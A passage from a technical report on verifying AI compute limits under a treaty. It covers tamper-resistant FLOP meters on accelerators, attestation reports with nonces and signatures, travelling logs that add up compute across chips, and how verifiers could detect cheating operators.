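2. If the numbers match and the record has a clean-shutdown marker, the meter resumes from the saved count. If the marker is missing, it adds one interval. If the record is one number behind, it adds two. If the record is further behind, the chip stays off and waits for an inspection.
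3. The meter raises the counter and saves the adjusted record without the marker. It reads the record back to check it, and only then lets the accelerator start.
4. As the accelerator works, the meter adds each operation to the lifetime count in fast memory. It calculates the session count by subtraction when someone asks for a reading.
5. After each interval of work, the meter raises the counter and saves a new record over the older of its two copies. If the save fails, the accelerator stops.
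6. When the supply voltage drops, the accelerator stops and the capacitor powers one last save, which includes the clean-shutdown marker. If that save fails, the meter recovers at the next start by adding the charge in step 2.

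## How does a verifier know that a reading is genuine, current and complete?

Even a meter that never loses its count has to report it over a network that the operator controls, and the operator can read, copy, delay or discard any message. Remote attestation methods let a distant party rely on a device's messages despite this. The main reference is *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The IETF published it for information only, and it defines no message format, so a treaty would have to define its own.

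### The device key

Each chip needs a device key, a secret signing key that exists nowhere else. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate this key itself. If the factory instead generated the key on another machine and copied it into the chip, the verifier would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy. The factory would also have to protect the key on its way to the chip, typically by encrypting it. The IETF points out that this raises the same problem again, because somebody must first have installed the encryption keys securely.

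If the chip generates the key pair, only the public key has to leave the chip, and it needn't be secret. But the verifier must be sure that the public key came from the chip. An operator who could substitute its own public key could sign any reading on an ordinary laptop. Under a treaty, inspectors could read each chip's public key at the factory, before the chip does any metered work, and enter it in a registry with the chip's serial number and owner.

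The manufacturer can also issue a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. The key that signs these certificates usually has its own certificate, signed by a more closely guarded key, and so on up to a root key. A verifier who has the public half of the root key can follow this chain down to any chip, checking at each step that nobody has revoked the certificate.

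The chain shows that some genuine chip signed a reading, but the verifier also needs to know which of the fleet's 100,000 chips it was. The IETF gives the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The registry identifies the chip. Rival states needn't rely on a single list. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each party monitoring manufacturing publish its own table of public keys, which anyone could compare with the others.

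All this assumes that the operator can't extract the key from the chip and that the manufacturer is honest. Both assumptions are harder to make when the operator or the manufacturer may be working for a state.

### From the counting circuit to the signature

A signature proves only where a count came from, so the meter must also protect the count on its way from the counting circuit to the security module that signs it. The safest arrangement is to put the circuit and the module on the same piece of silicon, connected by wires that no software can redirect. This isn't always possible, because many accelerators consist of several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to take such a package apart and reassemble it without altering any of the pieces. If the count must cross from one piece to another, the meter could attach an authentication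 code to each value, along with a number that increases each time, as replay-protected memory does for its writes. The security module would then reject any value that someone had altered or resent.

The signature must also cover the firmware's identity, because the firmware assembles the report. When the chip starts, a small program in permanent memory computes a hash of the firmware before running it. The security module includes this hash in every report, and the verifier compares it with the hashes of approved versions.

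Baker and colleagues identify two weaknesses in checks of this kind. First, a malicious version of the first program could hide its own presence, so inspectors may have to take a sample of chips apart layer by layer and scan the memory that holds the program. Second, a hash computed at start-up doesn't show what the chip runs later. An operator might use the approved firmware during a reading and different firmware the rest of the time. As one remedy, they propose a hardware counter that rises with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. A meter could include this count in its reports, and the verifier would expect it to be zero.

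### An example report

Suppose one of the example fleet's chips has worked at 40% utilisation for 347 days and has sent a report every day. Its lifetime count is now 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Today's report might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Device identity | Chip 48,213 |
| Firmware hash | 9c41…e7b0 |
| Lifetime count | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Session count | 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in session 12, which began 14 days ago |
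| Sequence number | 347 |
| Nonce | 5f02…a86d |
| Time | Day 347, 09:00:02 |
| Hash of previous report | 03be…71fa |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above |

A real report would break down both counts by number format and separately list any amounts added for restarts. Even at 500 bytes per report, the whole fleet would send only 50 megabytes a day.

The exchange that produces the report has six steps:

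1. The verifier generates a nonce, notes the time, and sends the nonce to the operator's host computer, which passes it to the chip.
2. The security module raises the sequence number, saves it, and reads the counts directly from the meter.
3. The module fills in the other fields, signs the report and gives it to the host computer to send back.
4. The verifier finds chip 48,213 in the registry and checks the signature with its public key.
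5. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the answer arrived in time, and that the firmware is an approved version.
6. The verifier compares the report with number 346. The sequence number should be one higher, and the hash should match the stored copy. The lifetime count should not have risen by more than 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the most the chip can do in a day at peak speed.

The host computer handles every message, but if it changes one, the check in step 4 or step 5 will fail.

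Suppose the operator has kept report 260, from 87 days ago, when the lifetime count was 0.9 × 10²². It discards the new request and sends the old report. The signature is valid and the firmware is approved, but the verifier rejects the report because it contains the nonce from day 260. Accepting it would leave 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of work uncounted. The same substitution across the whole fleet would hide 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 300 times the draft treaty's limit.

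### What happens if a field is missing

Each field prevents a different kind of cheating:

| Missing field | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Signature | Invent any reading |
| Device identity, with a separate key for each chip | Send an idle chip's reading in place of a busy chip's |
| Firmware hash | Run firmware that counts only part of the work |
| Lifetime count | Report some sessions and omit others |
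| Session count | Obscure the size of one run among years of other work |
| Sequence number | Discard a report without leaving a gap |
| Nonce | Send an old report, or one prepared in advance |
| Time | Misstate when the chip produced a stored report |
| Hash of previous report | Replace part of the chip's history |

Some of these protections overlap. Even without a nonce, the verifier would reject report 260 if it already had report 346. But if the operator's connection failed just after the verifier received report 259, the operator could have the chip sign report 260 the next day, keep it for 87 days, and send it when the connection returned. Its sequence number would be correct and its count higher than the last one. Only the nonce or a trustworthy time would show that the report was old.

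The hash of the previous report matters if the operator finds a way to restore the meter to an earlier state. Suppose the operator sends report 347, lets the chip work for another month, and then restores the meter to its state just before that report. The chip then signs a second report 347 with a slightly different count. When report 348 arrives, its sequence number and count look normal, but it contains the hash of the second report 347, not the hash of the one the verifier has.

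A nonce has one limitation that no other field fully makes up for. The IETF notes that it proves when the chip signed the report, but the values inside may be much older. If faulty firmware saved the count on day 260 and kept signing the saved number, the chip would answer today's request with the correct nonce and a count of 0.9 × 10²². Every report since day 260 would show the same total, exactly as if the chip had been idle. The approved firmware must therefore read the meter after the nonce arrives. It could also state how old the count was when it signed the report, so that the verifier can calculate the greatest possible age:

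age of the count ≤ time since the verifier sent the nonce + age of the count at signing

If the answer takes three seconds and the count was two seconds old at signing, the reading is at most five seconds old. The verifier still has to trust that the firmware measured the two seconds correctly.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch numbers

The IETF describes two alternatives to nonces. The chip can include in each report either a timestamp from its own clock or the latest epoch number, which a central source broadcasts to everyone at regular intervals.

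| Method | What it requires | How old an accepted reading could be |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A message to the chip for every report | The time allowed for an answer |
| Timestamp | A secure clock in every chip | The permitted age, plus any clock error |
| Epoch number | Regular broadcasts to all chips | The length of an epoch, or longer if the verifier also accepts earlier numbers |

Nonces give the tightest limit on how much a chip can compute after signing a reading. If the verifier allows one minute for an answer, the limit is 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per chip, or 6 × 10²¹ across the fleet. The main drawback is that the verifier must store every nonce until the answer arrives. This would hardly matter under a treaty, since daily reports from 100,000 chips require little more than one nonce per second.

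Epoch numbers save this effort because the same number serves every chip. But an operator could have its chips sign reports at the start of an epoch and send the reports at the end. With daily epochs, the fleet could do up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in between, more than eight times the draft treaty's limit. The next reports would include this work, but a day's delay in discovering it is significant when a fleet can break the limit overnight.

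An attacker can also interfere with the broadcasts. The IETF warns that someone who can alter epoch numbers could keep every participant in the same epoch indefinitely. Signing the broadcasts prevents this, and numbering them reveals any that are missing or out of order, but neither measure reveals a delay. A verifier that receives epoch numbers late may accept an old reading as current. A treaty verifier can avoid this problem by issuing the numbers itself. It should also make them unpredictable so that the operator cannot give the chip a future number in advance.

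Nonces therefore look like the best choice wherever the chip has a connection. The parties would still have to decide who issues them. In the IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft for a related use of attestation, one organisation may check a device's report while another relies on the result. The second organisation can supply the nonce, or check freshness itself by looking for the nonce in the result. Under a treaty, a state that didn't fully trust the inspectorate could do the same.

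### Secure clocks and isolated sites

A verifier can trust a timestamp only if it can trust the clock that produced it. The IETF notes that in many current systems, the only clock is outside the protected part of the chip, where the protected software can't trust it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building a secure clock from a monotonic counter that rises at a steady rate and is continuously corrected for temperature and pressure. An attacker might try to change the rate by heating or cooling the chip or interfering with its power supply. The chip could delete its keys when its sensors give abnormal readings, but a false alarm would leave an honest operator's chip unable to report.

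An operator would benefit most from making the chip's clock run fast. On day 260, it could move the clock forward and have the chip sign 87 daily reports in one afternoon, each with a count close to 0.9 × 10²² and a date in the coming weeks. It could then send one each day while the chip trained a model. To prevent this, the operator must not be able to set the clock, and the verifier should occasionally check it with a nonce. The IETF describes a method in which one nonce exchange measures the difference between the chip's clock and the verifier's, and later reports need only timestamps.

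Some operators keep their most sensitive computers disconnected from outside networks. The verifier can still check that a reading is genuine, because an inspector can bring a table of public keys to the site. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Nvidia supported checks of this kind for its own attestation in 2025. Showing that readings are current is harder. The inspector can't leave a month's supply of nonces with the operator, because the operator could give them all to the chip on the first day.

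The verifier could instead install its own sealed device at the site to issue nonces at random times and store the answers. A simpler method is to have each chip store a timestamped report every day. When an inspector visits, the chip produces one more report with a new nonce. Because each report contains the hash of the one before, this final report also confirms all the stored ones. The latest lifetime count doesn't depend on the clock, although the dates of the earlier reports do.

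The main cost is delay. If inspectors visited once a month, the example fleet could do 10²⁶ FLOP before anyone outside saw a reading.

### Chips that don't report

A fresh report from one chip gives no information about the others. An operator could send perfect reports from 90,000 chips while the other 10,000 trained a forbidden model in under three days. To notice the missing reports, the verifier needs a complete registry of chips and a reporting deadline for each one.

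When a chip misses its reporting deadline, the verifier can treat it like a failed chip and assume it has run at peak speed since its last accepted report. At 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day, about 11,600 chips would have to go without reporting for a day before the assumed work reached the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If reports were due weekly, about 1,650 chips would be enough. For the lower limit on post-training, the figures are about 1,160 chips for a day and 165 for a week.

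Under this rule, a broken network cable would cause only a temporary overestimate of an honest operator's compute. When the silent chip reports again, its lifetime count shows how much work it did, and the verifier can replace the assumed figure with the true one. A dishonest operator would gain nothing by keeping a chip silent, since the assumed work would always be at least as much as the chip could have done.

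The parties would still need a way to resolve long gaps in reporting. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation, or defining it as a violation in its own right. The reporting deadline should allow for ordinary faults. The treaty should also let operators prove that they tried to report, for example by showing the reports to an inspector, because a rival could otherwise block a country's connection and then accuse it of hiding chips.

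Missing documents pose a similar problem. Baker and colleagues consider an operator that discards some of its workload certificates, and they list four ways to expose this:

- The chip stores a protected count of the certificates it has issued, and sends the count to the verifier with a signature and a nonce.
- The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory and proves that it has never lost power, for example by returning a password that the verifier gave it at start-up.
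- Each certificate states how much computing it covers, and the verifier compares the sum with the total it knows the operator used.
- The chip regularly sends its certificates to the verifier, and limits its own functions if it doesn't receive confirmation in time.

The meter's sequence number works like the first option and is probably the cheapest of the four. The second is fragile because a single power cut erases the evidence. The third works best if the certificates use a secure meter's counts, because Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could distort GPU-hours by running the chip faster than its rated speed. The fourth penalizes a failure to report even if the verifier does nothing, but a lost connection could then interrupt permitted work. States that reject a remote off-switch would probably reject this too and prefer to combine sequence numbers with the peak-speed assumption.

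Other chips can also help reveal a chip that doesn't report. Baker and colleagues suggest having the chips in a cluster check one another's certificates and record which chips took part in a job. If a chip that hadn't reported appeared in the other chips' records, the verifier would know that it had taken part in the job.

### What GPU attestation covers in 2026

Nvidia's H100 chip already supports some of these functions. It offers confidential computing, in which a protected environment keeps a program and its data secret even from the owner of the machine. The hardware signs evidence of its configuration, so a customer can check the environment before sending it any data.

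*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that in April 2025 Nvidia's version of this technology was still in early access and worked only within a single server with an AMD or Intel processor. Nvidia didn't claim that this version could resist sophisticated physical tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, from the same month, reports that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would support work spread over several GPUs.

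Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were using these functions to create records of how a developer had trained a model. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software that the machine loads at the start. A temporary key then signs the code and data that the machine loads later. With detailed logs, an auditor can use these signatures to check that the declared software ran. But a developer can still run other software that creates no record.

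These signatures cover what a machine loaded, but there is no published evidence that any GPU's attestation covers how much arithmetic the chip performed. In 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* found no sealed log in the H100, and Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant routes for reading a chip's activity did not yet exist. Existing products can therefore provide a device identity, evidence of the firmware and a signature, but protected counts and a history of reports that the operator can't rewrite would be new.

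### What the readings reveal

Even a report of only a few numbers can reveal a lot about an operator. Daily readings from the example fleet would show when a 29-day training run began and how large it was, probably before the operator announced the model. Separate counts for each number format could reveal that a developer had learned to train in 8-bit arithmetic. The firmware hash is also sensitive. The IETF warns that an attacker who knows a device is running a weak version can target it.

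O'Gara and colleagues worry that such leaks could defeat the purpose of an agreement. If developers learned of a rival's progress from its reports, or feared that rivals were learning of theirs, they might work faster and take less care. The problem is most serious for military computing, where even the amount of activity may be secret. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that operators always know what information a mechanism shares. With an open report format, the operator could read each report before encrypting it and sending it to the verifier.

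Rounding the readings would hide some details, but rounding each chip's count separately is dangerous because the errors add up. If every chip rounded its count down to a multiple of 10²⁰ FLOP, the fleet's total could be too low by almost 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit. Adding the exact counts inside protected hardware and then rounding the total would be much safer. If the hardware rounded the sum down to a multiple of 10²³ FLOP, less than 10²³ FLOP would be missing.

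*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes devices that exchange detailed figures over authenticated links and then issue a signed statement that a model used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total. The treaty would have to fix the permitted questions in advance, because a verifier that could choose a new limit each time could halve the range of possible totals with every question. Twenty questions would narrow the range to about a millionth of its original size.

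The verifier needs to know which chip produced each reading. The IETF describes a technique called Direct Anonymous Attestation, which proves that a device belongs to a large group without revealing which device it is. If the chips used this technique, an operator could answer every request with readings from the same idle chip.

Delaying disclosure can also protect secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping detailed logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and opening them only after an incident, or releasing them after a fixed delay. To make sure the operator can't change the readings in the meantime, each chip could immediately send the verifier a hash of its reading. The chip would have to include a secret random number in the hash, or the verifier could discover the reading by hashing every plausible count until one matched.

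The operator could provide a signed answer every day on whether any training run had passed the limit, and release the detailed counts six months later, when they would be less useful to a rival. A six-month delay without the daily answers would be far too long, since the fleet can reach the draft treaty's limit in about seven hours.

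## How are readings from thousands of chips added up into one training run?

A signed, current reading covers one chip, but a treaty threshold applies to a model, which thousands of chips may have trained together. If the example fleet uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model in seven hours, each chip's meter rises by the same small amount as it would if the chip had spent those hours answering users' requests.

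Adding up the readings from every chip gives the fleet's total compute, but not how much went into each training run. Suppose the total rises by 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. The operator may have used all of it to train one model, which would be twice the draft treaty's limit, or trained 25 models with 8 × 10²² FLOP each, all below the limit. The total is an upper bound on a single run only if that run took place entirely on those chips during those 14 hours. A run that began earlier or on another fleet may have used more.

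In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, James Petrie and Onni Aarne describe how an operator could exploit this by declaring that 80% of a data centre is doing inference and 20% is training, when the whole data centre is working on one training run. Records of which chips exchange data might expose that lie, but they would not expose an operator that presents successive parts of one long run as unrelated runs.

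### A log that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne propose keeping track of which chips' work could have contributed to each result. Their design places an interlock on each accelerator's data path, under the control of a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through the interlock, which keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work could have influenced the data the accelerator now holds. The method has four steps:

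1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again, so that no earlier results remain.
2. Each interlock generates a new session ID and sets the count beside it to zero. The count rises as the accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another chip, its interlock attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving interlock compares the incoming log with its own. It copies any session it didn't already have, and where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

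The compute used to produce a result is the sum of all the counts in the log of the chip that holds that result. When there are two readings for the same session, keeping the higher one is safe because a session's count can only rise, so the higher reading is the later one and already includes the lower.

This assumes that each interlock has a correct, up-to-date count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting the count from performance counters, from the code the accelerator executes or from an estimate based on power. But an operator can reset today's performance counters, and power gives only a rough estimate. The log can therefore supplement a secure meter but not replace one. If every meter read 10% too low, the total for every model would also be 10% too low.

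### A worked example with three chips

Suppose chips A, B and C work on the same model. The first two rows below use the numbers in Petrie and Aarne's example, and the last two extend it. The final column shows the result if each chip kept a single running total and added to it any total it received.

| Event | Log of the receiving chip | Sum of the log | Single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B | A 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
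| B does 1,000 FLOP and sends the result back to A | A 2,000; B 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A does 500 more and sends the result to C, which has done 400 | A 2,500; B 1,000; C 400 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
| B does 700 more and sends the result to C | A 2,500; B 1,700; C 400 | 4,600 | 9,600 |

In the second row, the running total is 5,000 because A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000, which B's figure already included. The log avoids this double counting because it shows which part of the 3,000 was A's own work. In the last row, C receives a count for A (2,000) that is older than the one it has, and a count for B (1,700) that is newer. It discards the first and keeps the second, which gives 4,600 FLOP, the exact amount of work the three chips have done.

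At the end, A's log still adds up to only 3,500 FLOP. Nothing from C or from B's last 700 FLOP has reached A, so that work can't have influenced the data on A.

With a single running total, the error grows at every exchange. If two chips do equal amounts of work and add each other's totals after every step, their totals are about 52,000 times too high after 20 steps. Keeping the higher of the two totals instead would make the count too low, because it would ignore work that chips do at the same time. The example fleet's run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then appear to be about 10²¹ FLOP. Keeping a separate line for each chip avoids both errors.

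### How large the log becomes

Each line uses 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count. A log covering a million chips would take 28 million bytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. The example fleet's log would take about 3 MB. A record of every program the chips ran would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would produce about 1 GB of such records per second, or about 2.5 million GB over the 29-day run.

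A 30 MB log adds little to the gigabytes that chips usually exchange in large transfers, but chips also send each other many small messages, and the log would have to go with every one. Sending 30 MB takes 0.3 milliseconds over a network connection that carries 100 GB per second. Intermediate chips could reduce this delay by summarising the counts for a whole group. Some data centres also use network switches that combine results as they travel between chips. Those switches would need interlocks too, so that they could merge the logs along with the data.

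Streaming is also a problem because a chip sends its log before the result, and often starts sending the result before it has finished calculating it. Any work the chip does after sending the log could affect the rest of the result without appearing in the log.

Petrie and Aarne solve this by adding an allowance to the chip's own count before the transfer starts. If the chip uses up the allowance before the transfer ends, the interlock stops the transfer. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer is over, so that another chip's work can't be included in the result. An allowance of 10¹³ FLOP, for example, would cover ten milliseconds of work at peak speed. Across the fleet it would add at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft treaty's limit. The overcount doesn't build up with repeated transfers, because the receiving chips keep only the highest count for each session.

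### Earlier work disguised as new data

Training text and users' requests come from outside the cluster and have no log attached. An operator could therefore train a model up to the limit, save its parameters elsewhere, and load them into a "new" run as if they were ordinary data. The earlier compute would then be missing from the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes this kind of smuggling as an open but probably solvable problem.

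In Petrie and Aarne's first remedy, the interlock hashes all outside data and logs the hash along with the amount of data. This prevents the operator from later presenting different data to the inspectors, but the hash alone doesn't show where the data came from. An auditor would examine the dataset, perhaps by checking the sources of random samples, and sign its hash. The verifier could then check that the signed hash matches the one in the log.

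Random samples from a dataset would probably include part of any model hidden in it. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB. That is 0.8% of a 100,000 GB dataset, so the chance that 1,000 random samples would all miss it is less than one in 3,000. The model is harder to recognise if the operator has disguised its parameters, a difficulty Baker and colleagues also raise for workload certificates.

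Small amounts of unexplained data could enter, provided the interlocks record them so that they can't accumulate unnoticed. The allowance would have to apply to the whole cluster, because if each chip could accept 10 MB a day, the example fleet could take in 1,000 GB a day, more than the 810 GB model.

The other remedy is to require a delay. The auditor would confirm only that it had seen the hash at least, say, three months earlier, and would never need to see the data. An entry in a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, could serve the same purpose. This protects the operator's secrets much better than an audit. The operator could still reuse earlier work, but the delay would slow it down.

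The delay could cover just the data that goes into a model's parameters, since users can't wait three months for an answer. This rule is possible because the log's line for unexplained data stays attached to everything the chips compute from that data. A verifier could accept such lines in the log of an answer to a user and reject them in the log of a newly trained model.

### Ten runs and nine gaps

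Petrie and Aarne illustrate the delay with chips that halt a workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and accept its results as new input only after three months. They calculate that an operator would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays add up to 27 months. The example fleet would need 29 days for each run, so the whole sequence would take about three years, compared with 290 days without the delays.

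More chips would help the operator very little. A million chips could do all the computing in 29 days, but the operator would still have to wait 27 months.

The delays don't waste much of the fleet's capacity, however, because the chips can do other work during each gap. The operator could rotate among four models, training three while the fourth waited. After about three years and three months, it would have four models, each trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

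Whether a wait of that length is a real deterrent depends on how quickly AI advances. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

longest useful run = 1 / (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

Training runs have a maximum useful length, beyond which a developer would get a better model by starting later with better chips, better methods and more money. At today's growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. With three-month delays, the example fleet could complete one run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a little over half of a second run in that time. The paper assumes much slower progress under a treaty like the draft, which raises the limit to 740 days. The fleet could then complete six runs, for a total of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed delay therefore becomes a weaker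 deterrent if the treaty slows progress.

The delay restricts an operator much more at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The fleet could fit nine runs of that size into 740 days, whereas without the delay it could do the same amount of computing in 2.6 days. Still, the resulting model would have received nine times the permitted compute. To ban such models, a treaty would need to add audits of outside data or make the delay much longer.

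### What the log overcounts and what it misses

The log records all work that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did. Suppose 1,000 of the example fleet's chips run an inference service together for 29 days, and their combined log reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. If one of those chips then sends a short message to a small training run, the entire 10²⁴ FLOP goes into that run's log and puts the run over the limit. To avoid this, operators would have to keep jobs strictly apart and restart chips before moving them from one job to another.

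Abandoned work can also inflate the total. Suppose an operator saves a checkpoint at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, finds at 4 × 10²³ that the training has gone wrong, returns to the checkpoint and trains for another 6 × 10²³. The finished model is the product of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but if the chips stay on throughout, their log will show 10²⁴, because each chip's count includes its share of the abandoned 10²³.

The operator can avoid this overcount by restarting the chips. In Petrie and Aarne's design, data that leaves the cluster can carry a signed certificate with its log. The restarted chips would begin new sessions at zero, load the checkpoint and add the 3 × 10²³ FLOP recorded on its certificate to their count. The operator would have good reason to present the certificate, because a checkpoint without one would count as unexplained data. The parties might still want to count the abandoned work, since the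 operator may have learned from it how to fix the run.

The log can also undercount compute. Petrie and Aarne note in a footnote that it may omit work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning for a model to learn from. For example, if 1,000 chips each perform 10¹⁷ FLOP on the same problem, and only one finds an answer while the other 999 send nothing, the answer's log shows 10¹⁷ FLOP, although the search took 10²⁰. The chips' lifetime counts would include the missing work, so compute accounting could show that it took place, but not which model benefited.

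### When chips fail during a run

Hardware fails often in large training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites Meta's report of 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. That is about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example fleet would have around 1,400 failures in 29 days, or one every half hour.

If a chip fails before giving its last reading, a verifier that adds up the chips' own readings gets an incomplete total. The travelling log mostly avoids this, because the other chips already hold the failed chip's count as of its last message. Any work it did after that never reached another chip, so it can't have affected the model. A replacement chip joins with a new session ID and a count of zero. For 1,400 replacements, the extra log lines would take up only about 39,000 bytes.

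Healthy chips should keep running after a failure where possible. Each restart of the whole fleet would create 100,000 new sessions, and after 1,400 restarts the log would be almost 4 GB, which is far too large to attach to every message.

The operator could also reduce the log on a checkpoint's certificate to a single total, but this can bring back double counting. If two later results came from that checkpoint and each included its compute in a plain total, adding the totals would count that compute twice. Giving each summarised checkpoint its own ID would solve this, because the interlocks could then treat it like any other line in the log.

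### Runs at several sites

If two data centres train one model together and all their chips have interlocks, the logs merge when the sites exchange results, just as they would inside one building. If the sites belong to different companies or countries, each partner could see how much work the other's chips had done. Summarising the counts for each site would hide most of this detail.

Results from chips without interlocks would have to enter as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying this data by a few seconds might be enough to prevent two clusters from secretly training one model in parallel. The delay would hinder conventional training, in which chips exchange results constantly, but would do much less against newer methods in which sites exchange results only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that ordinary internet delays have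 no significant effect on those methods.

O'Gara and colleagues point out another weakness, this one in limits on how clusters may connect. An operator who compromised only a few devices could use them as a bridge to pass combined results between two supposedly separate clusters and to remove the log from the data. By contrast, an operator would have to tamper with a large share of the chips to falsify a total based on each chip's own meter.

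### Models that start from existing parameters

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes tracing a model's compute back through signed receipts to the random numbers its training started from. If a developer starts from an existing model, the compute can be traced further back only if that model has a certificate. Models trained before the treaty won't have one, so the verifier would have to estimate their compute.

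Inherited compute alone could put a run over the draft treaty's main limit, as it could for a model distilled from Llama 3.1 405B. The log should therefore record inherited and new compute separately, so that the verifier can compare the new compute with the draft's limit for post-training.

Existing EU guidelines are much more permissive about further training than the draft treaty. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over 100 times the draft treaty's limit on post-training.

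Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the American reporting rule, since revoked, count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They chose this figure because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, 15% would be 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A percentage threshold may suit a reporting rule, but in a ban it would allow the most additional training for models that were already the largest.

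The EU is stricter about distillation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a distilled model's total includes the compute of the original model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that providers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A travelling log would include both automatically, because every output of a teacher model would carry the log of the teacher's training, and a student trained on that output would inherit the log. To count only part of the teacher's training, the parties would have to subtract the rest.

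An accurate total can still understate a model's abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging a trained model takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a large one from scratch. At the upper end of that range, a model with a recorded total just under 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained from scratch with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Registering clusters and adding their totals

A simpler method is to register which chips work together and add up their session counts. O'Gara and colleagues stress that the verifier must know which devices belong to a cluster, or the operator could report only some of them.

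Petrie and Aarne describe how chips could provide this list themselves. The operator declares which chips will exchange data, and each chip's guarantee processor requests approval for its connections from an outside authority. The chips then encrypt everything they send and share the keys only with approved chips. The authority learns which chips are in the cluster before the work starts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, which is one reason to use dedicated circuits.

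O'Gara and colleagues also describe two ways to limit a cluster's size. Its chips could be fixed in advance, or a regulator could set a maximum number of connected chips and change it later. They do not resolve how to replace broken chips in a fixed cluster without letting the operator add extra ones. At the failure rate Meta reported, a group of 128 chips would have about 22 hardware failures a year, though not all would require a new chip.

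Adding up the totals is enough when a cluster is too small to break the limit. For instance, 500 of the example fleet's chips can do 6 × 10²³ FLOP in two weeks at peak speed. If the verifier knows that the cluster was isolated and that no partly trained model came in from outside, it can rule out a new run of 10²⁴ FLOP without examining the work. The total is also enough when an operator dedicates a cluster to one declared run from start to finish, since every operation then belongs to the same model.

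Registration isn't enough when a large cluster does many jobs at once, or when a model moves between clusters. It also doesn't detect a run that the operator has divided among several sites, each too small to require registration. These cases justify the added complexity of a travelling log. A treaty could begin with registration, which needs far less new technology, and require the log only for clusters whose totals are high enough to allow a violation.

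Neither method covers unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and a treaty would also require states to declare their chips, so an official register should be much more complete. But a register that missed 1% of the world total would still leave out about 200,000 chips, twice as many as in the example fleet.

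## Can the meter withstand an operator that is a state?

A state with advanced laboratories can probably defeat the physical protection on any one chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reaches that conclusion about the best secure enclosures available, but does not estimate what each attack would cost. A treaty can still work if one chip's meter is compromised, but it fails if the operator can alter enough chips to pass the threshold before an inspector finds one of them.

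### Customers, companies and states

A cloud customer controls only the programs it runs, so the cloud company's own controls already protect the meter fairly well.

A company that owns its chips can also open the case and change the firmware. Ansari expects companies to attack mainly through software, for example by changing the firmware or exploiting errors in the meter's logic, and thinks existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop these attacks. A company would also need to keep its cheating secret, and since any employee might become a whistleblower, it would have to rely on a few trusted people and a small number of chips. Larger groups have still cheated, as in the Volkswagen scandal, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to cheat in emissions tests.

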